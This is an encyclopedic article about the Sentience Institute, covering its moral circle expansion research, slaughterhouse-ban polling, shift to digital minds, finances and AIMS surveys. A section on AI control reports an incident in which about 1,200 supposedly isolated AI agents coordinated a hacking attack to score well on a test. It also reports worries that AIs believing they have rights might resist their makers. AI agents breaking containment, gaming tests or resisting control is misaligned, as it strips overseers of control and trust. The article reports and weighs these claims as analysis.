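# The Sentience Institute and its research on moral circle expansion and attitudes toward AI sentience

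## Founding and the case for expanding the moral circle, 2017 to 2020

The Sentience Institute is a small American non-profit think tank that studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese, who both now use the surname Anthis, founded it in June 2017. Its early research was about farmed animals, but most of its current work is about digital minds, which are AI systems that have, or appear to have, mental faculties such as reasoning or emotion.

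Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts for their own sake. The historian William Lecky used the image in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in 1981. *Our Perspective*, a statement of the Sentience Institute staff's outlook, describes the circle as a series of rings. Beings in the inner ring get full consideration, those further out get less, and those outside the circle get none. The staff want every sentient being in the inner ring. By this they mean that each being's own interests should get full weight, not that a hen and a human should get the same treatment.

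The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many members, including the institute's founders, also accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly because so many beings may live then.

### A split and a starting grant

Both founders had worked for Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. In 2017 the project split in two. One part kept the name and continued running political initiatives in the German-speaking countries, and the other became the Sentience Institute. The foundation gave the institute $60,000 to cover its costs through December. In its launch announcement, the institute said it would start interviewing for a third team member once it had raised another $23,000.

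The mission already covered all sentient beings, whatever their species or "substrate" (the material a mind runs on). The founders thought this was too much to take on at first, so they started with farmed animals. Companies were giving up eggs from caged hens, the plant-based Impossible Burger had launched, and the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into farmed animal work. Advocates therefore had substantial funding behind their strategic decisions but, in the founders' view, lacked research to guide them.

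The founders also promised to change direction, or even disband, if they could do more good elsewhere. If their research gave advocates nothing new to act on, they would move to outreach and movement-building. If it did but advocates ignored it, the founders would consider carrying out the neglected strategies themselves. When a reader asked how they would track this, they replied that they planned to record predictions and count influential advocates who changed their minds, but that many specific plans were "still up in the air".

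### From caring about animals to the far future

The fullest statement of the case came four years later in *Moral circle expansion*, an article in the journal *Futures* by Jacy Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez (2021). Under the article's definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if, and only if, a number of entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. The definition leaves open whether the change was good, so people who disagree about who deserves concern can still agree that a circle has grown. It also measures gross rather than net change, so a society that stops caring about 1,000 individuals and starts caring about 200 others has an expanded circle in this sense.

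Anthis and Paez's ethical argument has two premises. The first is that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, because deciding what to do involves weighing how an action affects others for better or worse, and a being that can feel can be better or worse off. The second is that people now consider the interests of only some sentient beings. Anthis and Paez point out that about 87% of US adults believe farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms and the share of self-described vegetarians has stayed near 5 or 6% since 1999. They conclude that the moral circle ought to be wider. Neither premise requires utilitarianism or the view that all sentient beings matter equally.

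That alone would not make the work more important than curing disease or preventing extinction. Anthis and Paez base their claim about priority on the number of beings at stake. There are about 8 billion humans alive, over 100 billion domestic animals, and perhaps more than a quintillion (10^18) insects and other tiny wild animals. If humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that contains our own, the human population could reach 10^38. The same resources could support even more minds if they were simpler than ours.

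They then argue that people may neglect many of these future beings. They worry about stagnation, in which the moral circle keeps growing but never includes everyone, and have little fear that societies will stop caring about women or children. Sentient computer programs might be so unlike humans that people would fail to care about them or to notice that they were sentient. People might then use such programs for labour, entertainment or experiments, much as they now use farmed animals. Longtermists call the risk of suffering on that scale an s-risk.

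Anthis and Paez use a thought experiment to argue that even a small chance of such an outcome should weigh heavily. In it, someone can create a world with a 99% chance of lives better than any human has lived and a 1% chance of lives worse than any human has endured. Anyone who thinks that 100 days of bliss could not make up for one day of constant torture should probably refuse. They add that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally should still temper their optimism to account for the chance that they are wrong.

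The argument also requires that advocates can widen the circle and that widening it for one group helps the next. The historical evidence is that the same people often took up several causes. William Wilberforce campaigned against slavery and helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended abolition, the equality of women and the moral consideration of animals. Anthis and Paez also consider whether economic change, rather than advocacy, widened the circle. They respond with Seymour Drescher's finding, in his history of British abolition, that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it. They also cite psychological studies in which people who rank humans far above animals tend to show more racial prejudice.

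This is the weakest part of the case. An egalitarian temperament may lead a person to care about both foreigners and pigs, which would produce the correlation even if persuading someone to care about pigs did nothing for foreigners. Wilberforce's two causes show that one reformer can hold both concerns, but not that abolition made the British public kinder to animals. Although Anthis and Paez call the evidence initial and ask for more research, they firmly conclude that people who want to do the most good should make expansion a priority. They would start with those now at the edge of the circle, and suggest that concern for farmed animals may be a "gateway" to concern for future beings. Legal personhood for a few animals, for example, might set a precedent for artificial minds.

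### Against AI alignment

Earlier, on 20 February 2018, Anthis (2018) had published *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, which ranked this work above using AI alignment to reduce extinction risk. Alignment, the effort to make an advanced AI behave as its designers intend, was then probably the movement's favourite way to reduce that risk.

The post's argument depends heavily on the judgement that the far future has an expected value close to zero, because very bad outcomes are likely enough to offset the good ones. If so, ensuring humanity's survival achieves much less than most longtermists suppose, and improving how the survivors behave achieves more. The advisory group 80,000 Hours had argued that survival keeps options open and that later generations can decide what to do with them. Anthis replied that keeping options open is valuable only if those generations will choose well,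 which is uncertain.

Anthis considered moral circle expansion's advantage in scale fairly weak. If the best future is worth V and the worst −V, better values could in principle improve the outcome by up to 2V, while preventing extinction could improve it by at most V, from a baseline of zero. The gap in neglect looked larger, since the Sentience Institute was the only organisation in the movement explicitly committed to moral circle expansion, while many worked on alignment. But that comparison depends on whether animal charities count as working on moral circle expansion. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-recommended charities spent around $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work.

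Anthis conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing a society's values, and called this the strongest opposing argument. Anthis described most of the remaining judgements as intuitions. The post also disclosed that a donor, who did not necessarily agree with its argument, had promised the institute $1,000 if it was published, and it discussed at length the biases that might push a reader either way. This openness is to Anthis's credit, but the ranking is still best read as the considered but uncertain judgement of someone who had already chosen the work.

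One commenter on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* challenged the link between the two causes. The commenter considered the ways AI might lead to a dystopia and found few in which a wider moral circle would have made the crucial difference. For instance, an AI that escapes its designers' control will not share their values, however generous those are. Anthis had accepted that point for some cases, but guessed that values would matter in somewhat more scenarios than alignment would, including ones where AI develops slowly or never becomes very powerful.

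### Has the circle grown, and would it stay grown?

History does not show a steady widening of the moral circle. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now care less about dead ancestors, supernatural beings and the natural environment than they once did, and that some Roman philosophers included all animals in natural rights while later thinkers left them out. They also distinguish the circle people report from the circle their choices imply. The reported circle seems to be growing in some societies, but the implied circle has clearly narrowed if one counts the animals on factory farms, which are the hardest case for the idea of steady widening. They argue that an uncertain trend gives advocates more to do, since changing the direction of moral change may achieve far more than speeding it up. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but it does little to show that advocates can change the direction.

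The same examples also weaken another of their replies. Critics might worry that if the circle grows too wide, beings with no real claim will take resources from those who have one. Anthis and Paez answer that people should weigh each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be right, and that history contains far more wrongful exclusions than wrongful inclusions. But if sentience is what matters, past concern for spirits was a wrongful inclusion, and it was very common. Their claim would be easier to defend if it compared the harm done by each kind of error, since slavery and factory farming have plainly done more harm than offerings to ancestors.

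Another question is whether today's attitudes will last. Suppose a campaign raises a society's concern for animals by an amount k. If values then wander at random, the expected gain a thousand years later is still k, because the random steps average out. If values instead drift back towards some natural level and keep only a fraction r of the gain each year, k × r^n remains after n years, which soon approaches zero. Anthis doubted that any such natural level exists. The post also stressed "value lock-in", the possibility that a powerful AI or fast-moving space colonies will fix the values of their time more or less permanently, which would make it urgent to improve those values beforehand. Lock-in would preserve a good change made in time, but nobody knows when it might happen or whose values would count.

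Another critic of moral advocacy, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had argued in 2013 that people's values change as they reflect and that promoting one's own values can be zero-sum. Anthis answered that hardly anyone holds a small moral circle as a deep conviction, the way many people hold their religion, and that people seem willing to widen it when someone raises the subject.

Even lasting concern for a being may not help it. Suppose Susan sincerely believes that animals' interests matter, but also believes that any life is better than never existing, so she supports factory farming because it brings billions of animals into existence. If she used to ignore animals, her moral circle has expanded under the definition in the 2021 article, yet farmed animals are no better off. Learning more about what animals feel might never change her mind, because her error, if it is one, is partly about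 value. The reply that future decision-makers will know more and correct such mistakes therefore works only for errors of fact. Susan would not count as a success under the institute's stated goal, which mentions each being's specific interests, but she would on a survey question about whether animals deserve consideration.

### Case studies and a surprising poll

In its early research, the institute mostly left these puzzles aside and looked for lessons that animal advocates could use. The founders first summarized the evidence on disputed questions of strategy, such as whether to confront the public and whether to ask people to eat less meat or none. Historical case studies followed. One examined how British campaigners turned opinion and law against slavery, and another examined why France embraced nuclear power when the United States did not. A third used genetically modified food to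 study how the public might receive other new food technologies, including meat grown from animal cells. Jacy Anthis drew on much of this work in the book *The End of Animal Farming*, published in November 2018.

A poll of 1,094 US adults, reported in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017), got far more attention. The polling company Ipsos balanced the sample to match the census. Of those who gave an opinion, 47.4% agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming. Before collecting the data, the institute had published a prediction that support for the slaughterhouse ban would be between 15 and 42%. In the same survey, 97.5% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose. Anthis suggested that advocates might succeed with stronger proposals than they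 were using.

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, at Oklahoma State University, thought the number "frankly seemed outrageous" in a country where more than 90% of people regularly eat meat. They repeated the questions almost exactly in *Food Demand Survey* (Norwood and Murray, 2018), with at least 1,000 people. This time 47% of all respondents agreed with the ban, compared with about 42% in the original. They then asked supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat and that people could not eat meat without them. About 27% said no, and counting them as opponents lowered support to 34%. Norwood and Murray considered even that too high, because earlier questions about discomfort with the food industry may have nudged people towards a ban.

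So the result was not a fluke of sampling. Later researchers tested whether it measured support for a ban by spelling out what a ban would mean. In 2019 Norwood and Logan Britton gave some respondents the original statement and others a version that added "and will stop eating meat". *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) mainly examined how one question affects answers to the next and found small effects, which weakens the earlier suspicion about question order. The extra words made a larger difference, with 26% agreeing with the original statement and 18% with the longer one. Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities later calculated these percentages from their raw data, though Norwood had not confirmed them.

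Rethink Priorities also ran two surveys of its own, reported in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (Dullaghan, 2022). Respondents read a description of a proposal before Congress, an explanation of what slaughterhouses do and an argument on each side. In the first survey, of 700 people, 20.4% supported the ban. Support was 7.9% among those also asked to explain their answer, though the margins of error overlapped. The second survey asked all 2,698 respondents for their reasons and found 15.7% in favour and 67.7% against.

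These figures are closer than they look, because the institute excluded people without an opinion and the others mostly did not. Where possible, the table shows each survey's results both with and without those people.

| Survey | Wording | Support, all respondents | Support, those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | Plain statement | about 42% | 47% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 | Plain statement | 26% | 42% |
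| Britton and Norwood, 2019 | Adds "and will stop eating meat" | 18% | 24% |
| Dullaghan, second survey, 2022 | Definition, arguments, request for reasons | 16% | 19% |

By the institute's own measure, support for the plain statement held up fairly well in 2019, but it fell by almost half when the statement mentioned giving up meat. The most likely explanation is that many people associate slaughterhouses with animal suffering and want the suffering to stop, but don't want to give up meat.

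In a reply to the Rethink Priorities post, Anthis argued that no wording is objectively correct, and that "it is wrong to kill animals" is an unappealing case for a ban. The institute's 2021 survey had presented gentler arguments for and against, about reducing harm and keeping familiar meat. Average support for ending animal farming was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, a little above the midpoint. Anthis's argument is a reasonable defence of the poll as a measure of sentiment but a poor defence of using it to choose campaigns, since opponents of a real ban would make sure that voters heard about the cost.

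Few actual votes have been held, and they do not closely match the poll question. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city, but its campaigners objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby, not to slaughter itself. A Swiss proposal to ban factory farming won 37% of the vote.

The institute repeated the survey in 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025 (Anthis and Ladak 2026, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*). The questions listed in Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* now include a reversed one, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", which helps separate real support for a ban from a tendency to agree with any survey statement.

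## Why the institute turned to digital minds, and who staffs and funds it

Most of the institute's other work moved to AI while the animal survey continued. The shift began in late 2020, when the institute added artificial sentience (sentience in a built system rather than a biological one) as a second focus alongside farmed animals, according to its end-of-year summary (Sentience Institute, 2021). In its next summary, the Sentience Institute (2022) described digital minds research as its main focus. In March 2023, Jacy Anthis (2023) called it "now our primary focus" in *Key Questions for Digital Minds*. Some animal research continued, by then funded by donations earmarked for it. Janet Pauketat (2026) reported in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute had run the animal survey through 2025 despite its focus on digital minds.

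In the Into AI Safety interview *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, Anthis said that AI had been part of the plan since about 2014 and that the publication of *The End of Animal Farming* in 2018 seemed a natural point to switch to it. When a reader asked in 2021 why the institute had waited, it gave mostly practical reasons. The founders had doubted that they could raise much money for artificial sentience in 2017, and several useful animal projects, such as the historical case studies and a national survey, had nobody to do them. Since then, other groups had taken up farmed animal research, while no organisation had set out to build a field around artificial sentience.

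### The case for studying artificial sentience

Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, gave the fullest early statement of the reasons in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (2021). It opens with a thought experiment in which doctors treat a brain disease by replacing damaged neurons with chips that do exactly the same job, a few thousand at a time, until no biological neurons remain. The patient thinks and acts as before and feels no different at any stage, so it seems that an artificial brain can be sentient. The thought experiment supports the possibility of sentience only in machines that closely copy a brain's workings, and a sceptic would deny that the patient's experience survives the treatment. Harris also searched the academic literature for views on whether artificial sentience is possible. Of 22 works that offered one, 12 concluded that it was possible or would probably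 happen, one concluded the opposite, and nine were mixed or unclear.

If such beings are possible, there could be very many of them. Harris mentions emulations of whole human brains and programs running inside a superintelligent AI, and suggests that Earth alone might support many trillions of lives equivalent to human ones. The longtermist case for moral circle expansion would then apply even if only a small share of artificial entities were sentient.

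The second reason was that the subject was neglected but seemed unlikely to stay so. In a 2021 literature review, Harris and Anthis found 294 relevant academic works. The number was growing rapidly, but there was little empirical social science among them. Politicians had begun to take an interest too. A European Union proposal would have made the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and Saudi Arabia had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia. Harris argued that a small group could therefore still influence how the debate developed. In *Artificial sentience*, the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours gave the institute as one of two examples of places where a small group of researchers worked on the subject.

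Harris wanted research and contact with sympathetic academics to come before any appeal to the public, because the idea is easy to mock and some robot rights proposals had already met hostility. Anthis made a similar argument two years later, pointing out that the early public image of genetically modified food and nuclear power, both subjects of the institute's case studies, proved hard to change. In October 2021, Harris warned in *Prioritization Questions for Artificial Sentience* that the case for prioritizing this work rested on many "crucial considerations", any of which could overturn it.

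The third reason was to record public opinion before AI sentience became a prominent issue. Researchers usually start asking about a social issue only after it becomes prominent, when it is too late to get a baseline. The institute first ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2021, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). That was about seven months before the Google engineer Blake Lemoine drew worldwide attention by claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and about a year before the release of ChatGPT. This reason is the easiest of the three to accept, since a record of public opinion is useful even if no AI ever becomes sentient.

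In one of its first experiments, the institute asked people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity. It found no overall effect on their moral attitudes, though people who felt more empathy or closeness showed more concern. Another early study, of 300 US residents, looked for traits associated with moral consideration of AIs. The institute reported that the strongest predictors included being a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs, techno-animism (the attribution of souls or life forces to technology), and substratism (the view that AIs count for less because of what they are made of). These are correlations, so they provide little evidence of whether an advocate could change anyone's mind.

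### Which AIs would matter, and what "sentient" means

The institute's mission is about sentient beings, but an AI might have goals and preferences without feeling pleasure or pain. In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, a 2023 paper the institute supported, Ali Ladak asks whether such a system should have moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Ladak assumes that every sentient AI should have it, then reviews eight other proposed criteria, including consciousness, sophisticated thought, being alive and having relationships with people.

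To choose between them, Ladak asks whether an entity has interests that matter *to it*. A plant may have an interest in water, but there is probably no subject to whom the water matters. A being that experienced only the colour blue, and wanted nothing, would be a subject without interests. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined "Vulcans", conscious beings who have desires but no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and who seem to pass the test. The hardest case is a system with complex plans and preferences but no experience at all. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that it would be horrendous to dissect such a robot while its mother begged for its life. Ladak replies that the story's emotional details make it hard to tell what causes that reaction, and is unsure whether anything can matter to such a robot. Ladak nonetheless concludes that there is a strong case for including some non-conscious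 AIs whose preferences are complex enough.

Ladak is also one of the four researchers who wrote the AIMS paper, whose position seems hard to reconcile with this. Anthis and colleagues write that they view sentience and consciousness "not as facts of reality but as semantic labels" that people place on entities and that give those entities social status. This is a sensible working rule for a survey because researchers can measure who calls an AI sentient, and what follows from it, without first settling whether any AI is sentient.

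If being sentient were only a matter of being called sentient, then "all sentient AIs should have moral standing" would protect only the AIs that people had already decided to include. A hen that nobody thought could feel would have no claim either, which is the opposite of what the institute has argued since 2017. Ladak avoids some of this problem by asking only how people should decide to treat AIs and staying neutral on whether moral standing is a further fact about them. But Ladak also notes that people can respond to doubt about another mind by estimating the probability that it is sentient, and that this works less well for anyone who thinks there is no fact to estimate.

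Anthis's philosophical work suggests a way to combine the two. In a 2022 paper, Anthis argued that phrases such as "what it is like" to be something are too vague for the question "is this entity conscious?" to have a precise answer. Yet in the Into AI Safety interview, Anthis said that a being suffering alone on a desert island suffers whether or not anyone knows it is there, and that some processes inside brains, and possibly inside AI systems, are morally significant. On this view, the processes that the word "sentient" refers to are real, but people choose exactly what the word covers. This position is coherent and fits Ladak's argument well, but it is weaker than the sentence in the AIMS paper, which readers could easily take to mean that claims about sentience cannot be right or wrong.

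### Would moral concern make AI harder to control?

The strongest objection to the institute's aim is about safety. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that treating AIs as possible moral patients, or beings whose interests count, will make them much harder to control. He thinks today's systems feel nothing and that consciousness probably requires a living body, but his argument about control does not depend on either view. An AI more capable than humanity would already be difficult to contain, and one that believed it had feelings and rights might resist its makers because it thought it had been wronged.

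Suleyman's target is Anthropic, which trains its AI model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, where Claude's moral status is described as uncertain. He calls the reasoning circular, because Claude learns in training to express this uncertainty and people may then take what it says as evidence of an inner life. In the essay, he also cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated a hacking attack to learn how to score well on a test. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. EconoTimes, in *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), reported on 1 December that he had repeated the objection and said Microsoft would not adopt similar measures.

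Others had already rejected the idea that people must choose between AI welfare and human safety. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in August 2025 that the two are not fundamentally in tension and that many measures could serve both. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* acknowledges real conflicts but warns that dwelling on them could make people miss policies that protect both humans and AIs. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, an AI welfare research group, responded to an earlier essay by Suleyman by saying that people can worry about several things at once. AI News quoted her in *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on Seemingly Conscious AI*.

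Anthis claimed in 2023 that properly including AIs in the moral circle could reduce conflict with them and make human extinction less likely. He also argued that alignment may require it, because it is hard to align the goals of two groups when one oppresses the other.

Neither side has much direct evidence. The hacking incident shows that agents can escape control while pursuing a test score, without believing they have rights, so it is a reason to improve containment whatever one thinks about welfare. Anthis's claim assumes that AIs will have interests of their own that mistreatment would frustrate, which is part of the dispute. Suleyman's argument has little force against research into whether a model might suffer, because a company can do that research without training the model to think of itself as a victim. The argument is stronger against legal rights, since a right not to be switched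 off would directly limit human control. The dispute is mainly about Anthropic. Suleyman does not name the Sentience Institute in his objection, nor do Fish and Schiavo in these replies.

### What the institute has argued for in public

The Sentience Institute says its team works almost entirely on research rather than outreach. The main exceptions came after the release of ChatGPT, when Anthis gave a series of radio and podcast interviews and published two opinion pieces in 2023. One, "We Need an AI Rights Movement", appeared in *The Hill*. The other, in *Salon*, called for an AI safety programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The two pieces fit the view that concern for AIs and protection from them should be pursued together.

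The national newspaper article calling for an AI rights movement fits less well with the advice to do research first. It was public outreach, and it appeared in the same year as the essay in which Anthis tentatively put research ahead of policy and outreach. Anthis added in that essay that researchers should not wait too long, in case worse ideas took hold. Anthis has since sounded more cautious. In the Into AI Safety interview, Anthis said that Lemoine's campaign for LaMDA was well-intentioned but harmful on balance because it came too early, and that the current aim is to make discussion of digital minds more measured rather than more common. Anthis now also worries about the opposite mistake, in which people credit machines with feelings they lack and divert resources from beings that do feel.

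The institute's policy advice in academic papers is milder. Anthis and colleagues recommend safety-focused regulation such as the EU's AI Act, and suggest that designers adjust how human-like an AI seems to suit its purpose.

### The people

Kelly Anthis was executive director for the first three years, hiring and managing staff with Jacy Anthis, raising money and editing research. Most of the team that followed were researchers. Harris wrote much of the early work on artificial sentience in 2021. Pauketat, a psychologist, had studied collective emotions in social movements at Princeton, and Ladak came from economics and cognitive science. Michael Dello-Iacovo handled donor enquiries in 2023.

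The philosopher Brad Saad joined in 2022 to write a report on computer simulations and catastrophic risks. The institute was not the main funder of his other work. Staff biographies from about 2023 also list Spencer Case, a philosopher who studies whether objective moral facts exist, and Katerina Manoli, who was then a doctoral student at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig and had researched how people perceive artificial agents.

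One of the institute's hiring rounds drew 123 applications for a single post. In early 2022, about 200 people applied for two kinds of job, and the institute hired three of them. It said that in each round it had turned away several people it would have been happy to hire.

Pauketat was still a research fellow as of 14 January 2026 and signed the institute's annual summary, which does not list the rest of the team. The 2024 tax filing lists four unpaid directors: Jacy Anthis (chair), Kelly Anthis, Jorge Lugo and Sean Richardson. Jacy Anthis signed the filing as a research fellow but took no salary. By the time of the podcast interview, he was also a researcher at Stanford University.

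### The money

*Sentience Institute Inc*, by Civic Intelligence, reproduces the main figures from the institute's Form 990s, the tax returns on which American non-profits report their finances each year.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 |
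| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 |

The institute's own summaries give lower totals because it writes them before the year is over. It had spent $109,825 by the 2021 summary, 89% of it on research, and $154,362 by the 2022 summary, 85% of it on research. By the 2023 summary it had spent $227,762, with 73% going to research, 5% to outreach and 22% to administration. Administration had been about 5% in each of the two earlier years. Staff time was most of the cost in every category.

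By July 2022 the institute had received $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* page. The $80,000 came from the Animal Welfare Fund in grants from 2017 and 2018, before the institute changed its focus. Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute* page also lists $50,000 from Founders Pledge, $25,000 from the Mercatus Center, and donations through charitable accounts at Fidelity ($60,100) and Vanguard ($50,000). The institute said its subject made fundraising harder because many funders supported either animal advocacy or longtermism, and its work fell between the two.

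The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founders had been among the two largest funders of effective altruism, and the Sentience Institute said the collapse left groups like itself "scrambling for funding" while other donors had little to spare. It did not report losing a grant from FTX. It also found that other organisations became less interested in the regular calls it hosted for digital minds researchers. By 2023 the institute was also attributing its funding difficulties to competition from the many new AI organisations. Its revenue fell by only about 10% that year, but in 2024 its donations fell to $46,641, about a quarter of the previous year's.

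The institute spent $110,727 more than it took in during 2024, but its assets grew because its investments gained $140,164. Those assets would have covered more than two years of spending at the 2024 rate if the investments held their value. About half of that year's spending, $81,805, went on salaries and benefits. Another $53,696 went on activities outside the United States, which may include paying researchers in Europe.

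Much more money became available for this kind of work in 2025. The Digital Minds Newsletter, which Saad co-writes, reported that the Digital Sentience Consortium, coordinated by Longview Philanthropy, had issued the first large-scale call for funding proposals on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Good Ventures, a major foundation, also appeared willing to support work on digital minds. The Astera Institute planned to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience research into how brains produce conscious experience and intelligence. This is not research on public attitudes, but the average annual spending would be several hundred times the Sentience Institute's 2024 budget. The Sentience Institute's latest filing covers 2024, so it does not show whether it received any of the new money. The new funding has weakened one of the institute's original reasons for turning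 to digital minds, which was that almost nobody else would pay to study artificial sentience.

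## The AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023

The institute's record of public opinion began with three surveys of American adults. In November and December 2021, its researchers asked 1,232 people 86 questions about AI minds, welfare and threats. In April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, they put the same questions to 1,169 different people. These two main waves let researchers track answers over time. In a supplementary survey from May to July 2023, another 1,099 people answered 111 questions, many of them about AI risk and regulation. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed all three surveys together in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* The paper's final version, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, appeared in 2025.

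### How the surveys worked

Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other companies recruited respondents from their panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. Quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education kept each sample close to the census, and nobody could take part twice. The researchers then weighted the answers to reduce the remaining differences. For instance, if a sample had too few young adults, each young adult's answers counted for a little more.

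Weighting makes results less precise. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, calculated that the 1,232 responses from 2021 were about as precise as 942 from a simple random sample. The 2023 sample needed less adjustment, and its 1,169 responses were equivalent to 1,109. The margin of error was about three percentage points in each survey. That margin covers only chance, not any bias that may arise because people who join survey panels think differently about technology from people who don't.

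Respondents saw definitions of the key terms at the start and again on each page that used them. "Robots/AIs" meant intelligent entities built by humans, including robots, virtual copies of brains and problem-solving programs, whether they exist now or only in the future. Sentience was given the institute's usual definition. The researchers did not define "moral circle" or "welfare". Many questions asked how far people agreed with a statement, on a six-point scale with a separate "no opinion" option. Others asked for a rating on a sliding scale, a choice between "yes", "no" and "not sure", or a number of years.

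Each survey also had an attention check. In the supplement, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the check began with the history of the word "robot" and then told respondents to answer "Agree". The survey software removed people who answered anything else. This catches many careless respondents, but someone who agrees with every statement would pass.

### Predictions and surprises

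Before collecting the 2021 data, four researchers preregistered ranges for most of the results, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reported that 53 of 77 results (69%) fell inside the ranges, 18 were above them, and six were below. The 2024 paper reported that about 80% fell inside.

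In March 2022, before publishing the data, the institute also asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to guess five results. Between 30 and 47 people answered each question. They guessed that 38.6% of Americans think AI could ever be sentient, while the survey found 34.8%. The table shows the other four results. Its last column is calculated from the share of people who chose "no opinion", whom the institute leaves out of its agreement percentages.

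| Statement | Forecasters' median | Agreed, those with an opinion | Agreed, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 24.4% | 57.7% | 48% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AIs | 14.8% | 37.2% | 32% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 30.3% | 27% |
| AIs may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% | 63% |

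The "no opinion" answers matter most for the ban, where they made up about 17% of responses. Of the people who had an opinion, 57.7% agreed with the ban, which is just under half of everyone asked. The forecasters' median was still only about half the true figure, whether or not the "no opinion" answers are included.

The forecasters came within four points on the questions about threat and whether AI could ever be sentient, but they greatly underestimated support for the ban and for legal rights, as well as agreement that AI welfare is important. The public may care more about AI welfare than the forecasters expected, or people may readily agree with statements on subjects they have hardly considered. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because it is hard to believe that in 2021 more than a quarter of Americans really ranked the welfare of robots among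 the most important issues in the world.

### What people answered

The table gives the main results from the two waves. Percentages are of people with an opinion.

| Measure | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AIs think analytically (average, 0 to 100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Current AIs have feelings (average, 0 to 100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% |
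| AIs may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| Support a ban on developing sentience in AIs | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Years until AIs are sentient (median) | 10 | 5 |

Ratings of AI's mental faculties rose between the waves, but people still credited AIs with much more thought than feeling. When asked directly in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes and 39.0% were not sure, with no significant change since 2021. About a quarter of the youngest adults said yes, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or over. In the supplement, only about 10% said ChatGPT was sentient, so many of those who believed a sentient AI existed must have had another system in mind, or none in particular.

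Far fewer respondents agreed with the more demanding statements about moral concern for AIs. In 2023, 76.4% said that torturing sentient AIs was wrong and 57.5% supported welfare standards for them, but 44.6% would include them in the moral circle and 35.6% would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment. Respondents also rated their concern for 11 kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest, at 3.43, and video game characters lowest, at 2.46. "Complex language algorithms", the closest item to a chatbot like ChatGPT, scored 2.90.

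Anthis and colleagues say that moral concern rose between 2021 and 2023. Ratings for particular kinds of AI did rise, but agreement with the general statements did not rise significantly. The shares wanting respect and moral circle inclusion for sentient AIs each fell by almost four points, though neither decline was significant.

Respondents' sense of threat from AI grew more clearly. The share who thought AIs might harm them personally rose by eight percentage points, and the shares who expected harm to Americans and to future generations rose by five or six. In the supplement, 48.9% said AI development was too fast, and 2.5% said it was too slow.

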